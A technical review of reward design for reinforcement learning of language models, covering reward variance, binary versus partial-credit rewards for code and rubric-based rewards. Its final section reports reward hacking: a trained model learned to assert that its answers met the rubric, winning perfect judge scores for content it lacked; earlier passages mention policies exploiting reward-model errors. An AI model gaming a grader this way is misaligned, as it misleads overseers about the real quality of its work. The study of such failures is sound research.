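A policy with only two possible answers, one that passes and one that fails, shows how slow training can be. If training follows the exact gradient, the pass rate $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$, the square of the reward variance. Gaining ten percentage points then takes about 58 times as long from a 1% start as from a 50% start. The theorem's minimum time differs only about threefold between the two starts, so the bound is loose. The constant $C$ also shrinks with the square of the maximum answer length, which makes the theorem useless for predicting how long a real run will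 take. The theorem guarantees that training is slow when reward variance is low, but it doesn't guarantee that training is fast when variance is high.

The example also shows that bad luck in sampling is only part of the problem, because the policy barely moves even though the gradient is exact. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a somewhat broader class of policies. If two rewards differ only on answers that the policy is very unlikely to give, the policies trained on them stay close together for some time, even with exact gradients. At first, therefore, a reward that is zero except on a few very rare correct answers trains the policy almost as if it were zero everywhere.

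### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose three equally likely answers have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a reward model scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. It ranks them perfectly, but its reward variance is 250,000 times smaller than the true reward's, so the theorem's minimum time is about 63 times as long.

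Razin and colleagues turn this into a second theorem, for policies in which every answer has its own adjustable parameter. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, and a very inaccurate one that raises it quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good answer far above everything else and ranks all the rest in the wrong order. Its training time depends mainly on how likely the starting policy was to give that answer. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful.

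A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. The proof uses two binary rewards. One gives 1 to a particular good answer and −1 to everything else, and the other does the same for a different good answer. A policy that already gives the first answer fairly often learns quickly from the first reward but can take arbitrarily long to learn from the second. For another policy, the reverse is true. Similarly, a set of difficult unit tests might be a good reward for a strong model but give a weak one no signal.

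The theorems describe plain gradient steps, so they apply only partly to GRPO. GRPO's updates do not depend on the scale of a group's rewards, which removes much of the disadvantage of closely spaced scores but risks amplifying meaningless differences. GRPO does not help with exact ties, which are what a binary reward produces.

#### The experiments

The main experiment used the 2.8-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. A public reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth in place of human preferences. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on its rankings, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own answers. They made a sixth by multiplying the ground truth's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which keeps every ranking correct.

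After putting all the scores on a common scale, they trained the policy on each reward for six epochs. They sampled two answers per prompt and used RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the mean score of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
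| Trained, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| Trained, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| Trained, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Ground truth, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |

The common scale sets the variance of all sampled scores, across all prompts, to 1. Each variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of the total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The baseline removes the rest, which comes from differences between prompts.

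The true reward rose much more slowly with the shrunken ground truth than with the less accurate reward models. During the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than the ground truth did, but this lead didn't last. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned model and could then fall as the policy exploited the model's errors.

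Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the training reward after one epoch and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the true gain. This correlation is negative in large part because of the deliberately shrunken model, which has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the true gain, at 0.94.

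The correlation between variance and the true reward was weaker in the replications. In four variations on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, it was only 0.26 to 0.41, while the correlation between variance and the training reward stayed between 0.66 and 0.94. Variance therefore helps predict how fast the training reward will rise, but it is not enough to predict whether the true reward will improve too.

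On the half of the prompts where the reward was shrunk, the policy also could barely move from its starting point, however fast it learned, because dividing the reward by 1,000 has the same effect on the best attainable policy as multiplying the KL penalty by 1,000. However, Razin and colleagues report that changing the penalty's strength made no noticeable difference to the trends.

A second set of experiments trained Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies of up to about 3 billion parameters, using four public reward models of up to 8 billion. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between policies, with both RLOO and GRPO. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy in the main comparison and produced the largest gains in training reward, but it was inaccurate, and true reward didn't rise correspondingly.

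### Signal, noise and relative noise

Razin and colleagues warn against confusing reward variance with the variance of the gradient estimate. Reward variance is how much the scores differ among the answers a policy is likely to give. Gradient variance is how much the computed update changes from one random sample of answers to the next. Averaging over 64 answers instead of 8 divides the gradient variance by eight but leaves the reward variance unchanged.

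Learning often depends mainly on a third quantity, the gradient variance divided by the squared length of the average gradient. This relative noise measures how much random variation obscures the direction the update should take.

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) argues that binary rewards make reasoning models more prone to false statements. The distinction matters for one of its theorems, in which the gradient variance is proportional to the chance of a correct answer but also "extremely high" when that chance is small, and these can't both be true of the same quantity.

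The theorem's set-up is simple enough to check. Without a baseline, the update from one sampled answer is zero if the answer fails. Suppose that it equals a fixed vector $v$ if the answer passes. Then

$$\text{mean}=p\,v,\qquad \text{variance}=p(1-p)\,\lVert v\rVert^2,\qquad \text{relative noise}=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

| Pass rate | Length of the mean update | Gradient variance | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
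| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 999 |

(The table takes $v$ to have length 1.) As passes become rarer, the gradient variance shrinks but the relative noise grows roughly as $1/p$. Li and Ng state in their proof that the variance is high relative to its mean, which is correct, but their theorem omits the qualification "relative to its mean". Subtracting the average reward as a baseline hardly helps, lowering the relative noise only from 99 to 97 for the two-answer policy at a 1% pass rate.

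With plain gradient steps, a low pass rate makes learning slow but not unstable. Most answers produce no update, and the occasional update is no larger than a passing answer would produce on an easier prompt. But most training doesn't use plain gradient steps. In GRPO, a single passing answer among eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each passing answer when half of them pass. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size, so a success after a long run of near-zero gradients can cause an unusually large change. Li and Ng trained with GRPO, so their concern about instability is more plausible than their formula for the plain gradient suggests.

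### Remedies that keep the reward binary

#### Larger groups and resampling

The most direct remedy is to sample more answers per prompt. At a 5% pass rate, going from 8 answers to 64 cuts the chance of a tie from 66% to 4%. Very hard prompts need many more. At a pass rate of $p$, bringing the chance of a tie below 10% takes about $2.3/p$ answers, which is 230 at a pass rate of 1% and 2,300 at 0.1%.

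Another option, known as dynamic sampling, is to discard tied groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Verma attributes this technique to DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Discarding a tied group loses no information about the reward, because its advantages are all zero. Filling the batch with mixed groups makes the updates steadier. Otherwise, if two-thirds of the groups are tied and the algorithm averages over the whole batch, the update is only a third as large as it would be if every group were mixed.

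Resampling doesn't reduce the average number of answers needed per success, which is 100 at a 1% pass rate however the answers are grouped. With groups of eight, getting one mixed group takes about 24 answers on average at a 5% pass rate and about 104 at 1%. If the replacements are new prompts, resampling also changes which problems the policy learns from. The filter keeps a prompt with a 50% pass rate 99% of the time and one with a 1% pass rate 8% of the time, so the batch fills up with problems of middling difficulty.

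#### Choosing prompts of middling difficulty

Developers can deliberately choose which prompts to train on. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One removes prompts whose measured pass rate $p$ is too high or too low, and the other samples prompts in proportion to their reward variance. For a binary reward, both favour prompts that the policy passes about half the time, where the variance $p(1-p)$ is largest. The second method also works with graded scores, so it can be used on tasks that have no verifier.

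*MMR1* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning about images and text, and justifies it by proving that the expected improvement from a basic policy-gradient step is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The factor of proportionality can also shrink, so halving the variance doesn't necessarily halve the progress. In the two-answer policy, for example, progress falls with the square of the variance.

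Filtering prompts by pass rate requires measuring the rate first, and a few samples give a poor estimate for hard prompts. A policy that passes a prompt 5% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row about two-thirds of the time, and a filter based on those attempts would remove the prompt along with those the policy never passes. Pass rates also change as the policy improves, so a selection made before training goes out of date.

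#### Giving rare successes more weight

Changing the objective can also make a success count for more on prompts where successes are rare. MaxRL (Tajwar et al., 2026) maximises $\log p$ instead of $p$, where $p$ is the pass rate on a prompt. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so a prompt with a 1% pass rate gets 50 times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate.

In practice, MaxRL divides one unit of credit equally among the passing answers in a group, then subtracts the group's average. If only one of eight answers passes, it gets an advantage of $1-\tfrac18=0.875$. If four pass, each gets $\tfrac14-\tfrac18=0.125$. The single passing answer gets seven times the advantage of each of the four, compared with 2.65 times in GRPO and 1.75 times in Dr. GRPO.

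A finite group limits the extra weight a hard prompt can receive. With eight answers, the average weight on a prompt with a 1% pass rate is about 6.8 instead of the full 100, because most groups still contain no success. The extra weight also applies to incorrect answers that the verifier passes by mistake, and these make up a larger share of passes on harder problems. If a verifier wrongly passes 1% of incorrect answers, about 1% of passes are false on a problem the policy solves half the time, compared with about half on a problem it solves 1% of the time.

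Ramasubramanian and colleagues extended MaxRL to continuous rewards, in the method that found much faster programs in their code experiment. Their method, TailRL, treats a continuous score as a series of pass/fail tests, one for every possible threshold $\tau$, and maximises the average log-probability of passing them:

$$\int_0^1 \log \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\big(r(x,y)>\tau\big)\,d\tau.$$

At each threshold, the sampled answers that exceed it share the credit equally. In the group of eight answers with partial marks of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, only the correct answer exceeds the thresholds between 0.6 and 1.0, so it gets all the credit for that range. After the mean is subtracted, the correct answer has an advantage of +0.46, the answer with 0.6 has +0.06, and the rest have negative advantages. The correct answer's advantage is almost 8 times that of the best wrong answer, compared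 with 2.6 times under GRPO.

Their maze experiment suggests that breaking ties is sometimes not enough. A model with 3 million parameters had to write a path through a maze, earning partial marks for ending near the goal and full marks only for a shortest path. Some starting policies found a shortest path in almost 1% of attempts and others in about 0.01%. With 16 attempts per maze, GRPO, RLOO and TailRL did about equally well from the better starting policies, but GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably from the worst ones.

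Ramasubramanian and colleagues also varied the number of attempts per maze, starting from a model that found a shortest path in 0.024% of attempts. TailRL hardly learned with 4 attempts per maze but improved sharply with 16, when a training step over 256 mazes would contain about one shortest path at the starting rate. GRPO stayed near its starting level even with 256 attempts, and RLOO never found a shortest path after training. Partial marks gave GRPO and RLOO score differences to learn from, but apparently did not steer them strongly enough towards the rare complete solutions over the common partial ones.

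### What a threshold throws away

When a binary reward is made by cutting a continuous score at a threshold, sampled answers can also get the same score because nearly all of them pass. Ramasubramanian and colleagues measured how much this hurts an image model trained to draw a box around the main object in a photograph. The score is the area shared by the drawn box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover together, so a perfect box gets 1. They trained one model with TailRL on the full score and two with MaxRL on pass/fail versions, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. TailRL reduces to MaxRL when the reward is binary, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of making the reward binary.

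| Reward used in training | Boxes scoring above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail at 0.5 | about 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Pass/fail at 0.75 | about 78% | about 63% | 24% |
| Full score | about 78% | about 63% | about 39% |

Each binary reward worked as well as the full score at its own threshold. Above that threshold, the reward didn't train the models to improve, since a barely acceptable box and a nearly perfect one earned the same reward. Sampling more boxes per image didn't help, because the reward still didn't distinguish between passing boxes. Training with the stricter threshold didn't reduce performance at the lower one, so a stricter threshold can be the better choice where passes are common enough to learn from.

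The overlap score is an exact geometric measurement. With a preference score, some of the differences that a threshold removes may be noise.

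## Partial credit for tests passed and criteria met

Developers often combine the results of many binary checks into a graded score, called partial credit. In the simplest case, the score is the share of checks that an answer passes. For programming problems, the checks are unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. For open-ended answers, a rubric lists criteria, and a judge, usually a language model, decides whether the answer meets each one.

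Suppose there are $K$ checks, and let $s_k(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ passes check $k$ and 0 if it fails. The partial-credit reward and the binary reward are then

$$R_{\text{partial}}(y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k(y),\qquad R_{\text{binary}}(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R_{\text{partial}}(y)=1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A program that passes all 20 of its tests gets 1 under both partial credit and the binary reward, while one that passes 19 gets 0.95 under partial credit and 0 under the binary reward. The two rewards therefore differ only for answers that fail at least one check. If every answer in a rollout group fails, the binary reward gives them all 0, while partial credit usually gives them different scores. Those differences are useful only if training the model towards programs that pass more tests also makes it more likely to write a correct program.

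### A controlled comparison on code

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the same models with each reward and kept everything else fixed. The 3,521 training problems came from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated benchmark of contest programming problems, and LeetCodeDataset, a similar collection. They tested the models on 403 newer problems from the same two sources. Each of the 768 training steps used 64 problems and 16 answers per problem, with no KL penalty.

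They used GRPO to train two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, and one non-reasoning model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with RLOO.

The study measures success with pass@k. If $c$ of $n$ sampled programs pass every test, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ passes is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ programs in which none passes. If 2 of 16 programs pass, for example, pass@1 is 12.5%, pass@4 is 45%, pass@8 is 77% and pass@16 is 100%. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@16 measures how many it solves at least once in 16 attempts.

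| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, partial credit | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Pass@1 was almost the same under both rewards, except for Qwen3-4B, which did better with the binary one. Pass@16 was about two percentage points lower with partial credit in every row, a difference of only about eight problems. In the first row, 15 test problems were solved only by the model trained on the binary reward and 8 only by the model trained with partial credit. If each of these 23 problems had been equally likely to go to either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.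 The drop is more believable because it appears in all four rows, although all four use the same test problems.

Partial credit also didn't help the model solve a new set of problems. On 97% of the training problems, the two models in the first row either both succeeded or both failed. Li and colleagues also trained the first model with a reward that gave harder tests more weight. They estimated each test's difficulty from how often three models, including the original version of the model being trained, passed it. The trained model reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, so the weighting didn't help either.

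With GRPO, partial credit raised pass@1 faster at the start of training, but the lead disappeared later. With RLOO, the early lead was smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which RLOO omits, amplifies partial credit when few programs pass every test. Suppose one program in a group of 16 passes a tenth of the tests and the other 15 pass none. GRPO gives that program an advantage of 3.87, the same as if it had passed every test. RLOO gives it an advantage of 0.1, compared with 1 if it had passed every test.

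### Why the denser signal did not help

Partial credit is useful mainly when programs pass some but not all of their tests, and Li and colleagues found that many did. Among the groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% contained at least three distinct scores, and 47.2% of the answers in those groups had a score strictly between 0 and 1.

They then examined the direction of the updates. From an early checkpoint of the partial-credit run, they collected 392 problems on which all 16 sampled programs failed. For each problem they also had a correct program $y^\star$, written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. They applied one small GRPO update based on the failed programs and measured how much it changed the log-probability of $y^\star$. For a small step size $\eta$, the change is approximately

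$$\Delta \approx \eta\sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x)\big\rangle .$$

The inner product measures how much making the failed program $y_i$ more probable also makes the correct program more probable. GRPO's advantages $A_i$ sum to zero, so if all 16 inner products are equal, the total is zero. The total is positive only if programs that pass more tests also tend to have larger inner products. In the experiment, the changes clustered tightly around zero, so the share of tests passed was nearly unrelated to closeness to the correct program.

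When Li and colleagues added a rewritten copy of $y^\star$ to the group and gave it a reward of 1, the update made $y^\star$ clearly more probable under both rewards. Part of this contrast was to be expected, because the added program was a paraphrase of the one whose probability they measured. They also tracked only one correct program, written by a different model, so the probe could miss progress towards another correct solution.

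One of the sampled groups shows how partial credit can mislead. The problem asks for a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the numbers together and then divided by each cell in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before timing out because the numbers were so large. Another program was closer to the correct method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. Training on partial credit made the first program more probable and the second less probable, although the second needed only a small repair.

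To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct one and label it as either a near miss or a wrong approach. Wrong approaches included a different core algorithm, a method that was too slow and code tuned to the tests. Both kinds appeared in the groups for 318 of the 392 problems. In 116 of these (36%), a program with the wrong approach passed more tests than any near miss. In 57% of all the groups, at least one wrong approach had a positive advantage while at least one near miss had a negative one.

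The 36% figure stays between 29% and 37% when the judge or its instructions change. The 57% figure is less stable, falling to between 22% and 27% when GPT-5.4 is the judge and to 22% when DeepSeek-R1 is given a stricter definition of a wrong approach. Conflicting updates are therefore common, but their measured frequency depends on how the judge distinguishes a bug from a wrong approach.

The same mechanism might explain the lower pass@16, though Li and colleagues didn't test this. When every sampled program for a problem fails, the binary reward produces no update, so the policy's range of approaches to that problem changes only through training on other problems. Partial credit concentrates probability on whichever failing approach passes the most tests. If that approach can't lead to a correct program, the policy is less likely to find one that can. Ramasubramanian and colleagues found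 something similar in their maze experiments, where partial credit for ending near the goal didn't reliably lead GRPO or RLOO to the shortest path.

### Other experiments on code

Mistral, a French AI company, also gave up on partial credit. *Magistral* (2025), the technical report on its first reasoning model, lists it among several ideas that didn't work. In a 250-step trial with a 24-billion-parameter model, a reward proportional to the share of tests passed lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 2%. The model's answers also grew longer more slowly, which may partly explain the lower score, because Mistral also found that reward rises with the logarithm of answer length. Mistral itself suggests that partial rewards encourage incorrect solutions and are more sensitive to small inconsistencies between implementations.

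The advantage of partial credit in that trial was that Mistral discarded only a third as much data. Mistral removes tied groups when it assembles a training batch, so the binary run had just as many informative groups per step but needed more sampling to find them. Mistral compared the two runs at equal steps, which leaves out the saving in sampling. At equal computation, partial credit would have looked better, perhaps by enough to close the gap.

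*Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result with an 8-billion-parameter model. After 100 steps, the model trained on partial credit scored 61.0% on LiveCodeBench and the one trained on a binary reward scored 59.2%. This 1.8-point gain is the relevant result. The paper also reports that rewards were higher on average and varied less with partial credit, but neither is evidence of better training. The share of tests passed can't be lower than a reward that is positive only when every test passes and negative otherwise, and low reward variance tends to slow learning, as Razin and colleagues showed.

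#### When the tests are wrong

A correct program may fail a unit test that is itself faulty, for example because the test's input breaks the rules of the problem. Under a binary reward, that one failure makes the whole program count as a fail. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial-credit reward designed for this situation. A program gets 1.1 if it passes every test and −0.1 if it passes none. Otherwise it gets a tenth of the share of tests it passes, which is always less than 0.1.

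Scaling down the partial credit changes the advantages only in some groups. Suppose four programs pass 100%, 80%, 40% and 20% of the tests. If the reward were simply the share of tests passed, their GRPO advantages would be +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, so training would encourage a program that fails a fifth of its tests. Zhang and colleagues' reward gives +1.73, −0.50, −0.59 and −0.64, which is close to the binary reward's +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. But if no program passes every test and each passes at least one, the factor of one tenth cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and the advantages are the same as if the reward were the share itself.

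In effect, the reward is nearly binary when the group contains a full pass and gives ordinary partial credit when it doesn't. This helps when a test is faulty. If a problem has 40 tests and one rejects every correct program, correct programs pass 39 and still have the highest scores in their group. The cancellation also explains why Zhang and colleagues saw little change when they varied the factor between 0.05 and 0.20, although setting it to zero clearly reduced performance.

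They trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on about 3,300 problems, using three sets of tests. The first came from an existing dataset, CodeContests+. They generated the second to catch programs that are almost correct, and filtered out invalid tests with automatically written checking programs. The third was a version of the second without that filter.

| Tests used in training | LiveCodeBench, binary reward | LiveCodeBench, partial credit | Difference |
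|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.4% | 66.3% | +0.9 |
| New tests, filtered | 67.8% | 68.4% | +0.6 |
| New tests, unfiltered | 66.0% | 67.2% | +1.2 |

Partial credit helped most with the unfiltered tests, as the explanation predicts, but the differences are small. Better tests helped more than changing the reward. With the binary reward, replacing the CodeContests+ tests with the new filtered ones added 2.4 points.

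Zhang and colleagues found that their filter removed about 30% of the generated tests, and that about 10% of the tests it kept were still invalid. If the invalid tests were spread at random across problems, only about 1.5% of problems with 40 tests would have none. If they also rejected every correct program, the binary reward could hardly have worked. Since it worked nearly as well as partial credit, the invalid tests were probably either concentrated in a few problems or harmless to most correct programs.

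#### Counting tests until the first failure

In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains from partial credit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to revise its own programs, using GRPO without a KL penalty. To compute the reward, they run the tests in order, count how many the program passes before its first failure, divide by the number of tests and square the result. With ten tests, passing the first adds 0.01 to the reward, and passing the tenth after the other nine adds 0.19. The order of the tests matters because passes after the first failure don't count, so a program that fails only the third test gets 0.04.

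| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 (167 problems) | LiveCodeBench v6 (175 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| Pass/fail | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Linear | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Squared | 70.4% | 61.6% |

Fu and colleagues argue that squaring discourages the policy from passing only the easy early tests. This fits GRPO, where squaring the rewards of three evenly spaced answers pushes the middle one below the group's average. But the reward doesn't obviously correct the misranking that Li and colleagues describe. If the slow program in the grid example passed the first 84% of the tests and then ran out of time, it would get $0.84^2$, or about 0.71, while a near miss that failed on an unusual input early in the sequence would get almost nothing.

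### What could explain the disagreement

| Study | Model size | Effect of partial credit on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4B and 7B | −1.3 to +1.0 points |
| *Magistral* | 24B | 2% lower |
| Su and colleagues | 8B | +1.8 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32B | +0.6 to +1.2 points |
| Fu and colleagues, linear reward | 4B | +4.0 to +4.5 points |
| Fu and colleagues, squared reward | 4B | +6.2 points |

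A short training run could account for one of the positive results. Su and colleagues stopped the *Klear-Reasoner* comparison after 100 steps. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, partial credit was also ahead early on, but the binary reward caught up over the rest of the 768 steps. A longer run by Su and colleagues might therefore have ended in a tie. Training length alone can't explain Mistral's result, however, since the binary reward was already ahead after 250 steps. Step counts are also hard to compare across these studies because the batches differ in size and content.

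The choice of algorithm explains less. All five studies used GRPO or a close variant, and none used a critic. Dividing by the standard deviation affected the early lead in Li and colleagues' experiments, but the final results were much the same without it. Mistral divides by the standard deviation of a whole batch of answers to different problems, so small reward gaps within a group of failed answers stay small. If partial credit did harm mainly because GRPO amplifies those gaps, it should have done less harm in Mistral's version.

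Differences in test quality fit the pattern better. The tests in LeetCodeDataset had all been run against known correct solutions, and Mistral discarded or corrected tests on which its collected solutions disagreed. Correct programs would therefore seldom fail in either case, leaving few for partial credit to help. Zhang and colleagues had many faulty tests and saw a gain from partial credit, which was largest without the filter. Su and colleagues also report flawed tests in open-source code datasets, and found in a separate experiment that removing suspect problems improved the final model.

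Another likely factor is how often the model writes a program that passes every test, since the binary reward gives credit only then. In the *RefineRL* experiment, pass/fail training raised the score by only 1.6 points on one version of the benchmark and 0.2 on the other, so partial credit was being compared with a run that had barely learned anything. Some training prompts showed the model a wrong program without any failed test and asked it to check the solution, and Fu and colleagues note that successful corrections were rare on these prompts. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, by contrast, models trained with either reward could solve about three-quarters of the training problems. Most problems therefore provided full passes to learn from, and the misleading comparisons between failed programs added little.

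Zhang and colleagues trained on problems that the model initially solved in 20% to 90% of its attempts, so scarce passes can't explain their gain. At a 20% pass rate, about one in six groups of eight answers contains no pass, and the share falls as the pass rate rises. Partial credit therefore seems worth having in two separate situations, when full passes are too rare to learn from and when the tests wrongly reject correct programs. No study has yet varied both factors while holding the model and the training length fixed.

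### Rubrics for open-ended answers

For a medical question or a request for a scientific explanation, no program can check the answer, so developers use rubrics instead. Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault. A language model acting as judge sets $g_j$ to 1 if the criterion applies to the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. The usual reward is the weighted sum divided by the total of the positive weights:

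$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0}w_j}.$$

This rubric for a question about sudden chest pain is loosely adapted from an example in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026). An answer earns 2 points for advising immediate medical evaluation, 2 for telling the reader to call emergency services and 1 for listing the warning signs. It loses 2 for unsafe advice about medication. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 4/5, or 0.8. One that meets all three but also gives unsafe advice scores 3/5, or 0.6. One that only lists the warning signs scores 1/5, or 0.2.

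In a group of these three answers, the GRPO advantages are +1.07, +0.27 and −1.34. Training would therefore make the answer with the unsafe advice more probable, because its good points outweigh the fault. A larger negative weight would prevent this, but someone has to choose a weight for every possible fault. A strict reward, which gives 1 only to an answer that meets every positive criterion and has no faults, needs no such weights. Here it would give all three answers 0, so the group would produce no update.

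Strict rewards quickly become sparse as rubrics grow. Suppose an answer meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently of the others. It then meets all of them 33% of the time with 5 criteria but only 1.8% of the time with 18. If answers are sampled in groups of six, all six get the same reward in 9% of groups with 5 criteria and 90% with 18. Real criteria are not independent, since a good answer tends to meet many of them at once, so the actual decline should be less steep.

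#### Four graded rewards for heart questions

Ahmadi and colleagues compared four ways of turning a rubric into a graded reward. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions about heart problems, using GRPO with six answers per question. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B judged the answers. Two of the rewards came from an earlier framework, Rubrics as Rewards. One is a weighted sum with fixed weights for four categories of criteria, from 1.0 for essential ones down to 0.3 for optional ones. For the other, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single overall rating instead of checking each criterion separately.

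The researchers designed the other two rewards themselves. The "hybrid" reward gives up to 15 points for the weighted share of positive criteria met, subtracts up to 4.5 for faults and adds 5 if the answer is perfect. The "complexity" reward subtracts half the share of faults from the share of positive criteria met and raises the result to the power 1.2. It then multiplies this by a factor that grows with the number of criteria in the rubric.

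| Reward used in training | Accuracy on 500 heart-related questions |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.2% |
| Weighted sum with fixed weights | 39.6% |
| Single overall rating | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | 49.8% |
| Complexity | 50.2% |

The test questions came from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The last two rewards did about equally well, and both clearly outperformed the first two. The comparison didn't include a model trained on the strict reward, so it doesn't show how much partial credit contributed to the final quality. The difference from the base model isn't due to reinforcement learning alone, because the trained models first learned the answer format from examples.

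Ahmadi and colleagues attribute much of the complexity reward's success to its factor for rubric size, which they say produces larger updates on demanding questions. It can't do so with GRPO, because all six answers to a question share one rubric. The factor multiplies their rewards equally, and dividing by the standard deviation then cancels it. Without the factor, the complexity reward is a slightly curved weighted score with a penalty for faults, fairly similar to the fixed-weight sum that did ten points worse. Differences in the weights and the treatment of faults may account for some of the gap, and ordinary variation between training runs could account for some too.

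A clinician co-author reviewed 56 answers from the best model and rated 61% of them clinically acceptable. The clinician rated only one answer "unsafe", but eight (14%) could have led to serious or life-threatening harm if a patient had acted on them without further advice. The most common fault was not asking for missing information about the patient. The clinician didn't review answers from the other models, so the comparison between rewards relies on automatic grading by the same model that supplied the rewards.

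#### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

Using the same judge for training and testing is risky because the policy may learn to satisfy the judge without satisfying the criteria. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report an example in *OPD Before RL*. They trained models on scientific questions with rubrics. The reward was a weighted sum of the rubric criteria, scored by a judge based on Qwen3-32B. Before reinforcement learning, some models imitated answers written by a larger model. Others wrote their own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token, a method called on-policy distillation. In both cases the larger model could see the rubric, but the model in training never could.

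After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of the answers from the model that had started with imitation and 1.7% of those from the model that had started with distillation. The flagged answers contained comments on their own correctness, structure or length, or direct references to the rubric.

One question called for a derivation in statistical physics. The first model's answer included statements that it presented the required steps, was at least 7,000 words long, made a factual argument and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it a perfect score. The second model's answer contained actual equations for the problem and scored 0.648.

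Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, this time instructing it to give no credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of its apparent quality had come from such claims. The second model's score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. In their main comparison, a different judge had to quote supporting text for each criterion about content, and the two kinds of training scored much closer together, at 0.815 and 0.829 for the 7-billion-parameter models. The models in that comparison had evidently not gone as far in exploiting the judge.

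The habit probably began with the imitated answers. The larger model wrote them to satisfy a rubric it could see, and some may have included comments on how they satisfied it. Reinforcement learning then made such comments more frequent because the judge accepted them as evidence. The distilled models also learned from a teacher that could see the rubric, yet they hardly developed the habit, so access to the rubric doesn't seem enough to cause it.

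Requiring every criterion to be met wouldn't have prevented this. The empty derivation had a perfect score, so an all-or-nothing reward would have given it 1 and the answer with real equations 0. The individual checks were flawed, and that affects the reward whether it gives partial credit or requires every criterion. Unit tests are flawed too, but a program can't pass one by asserting in a comment that its output is correct. A judge that reads the answer can give credit for content the answer only claims to include, unless its instructions require it to find that content.

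## Preference scores without a ceiling, and scores that level off

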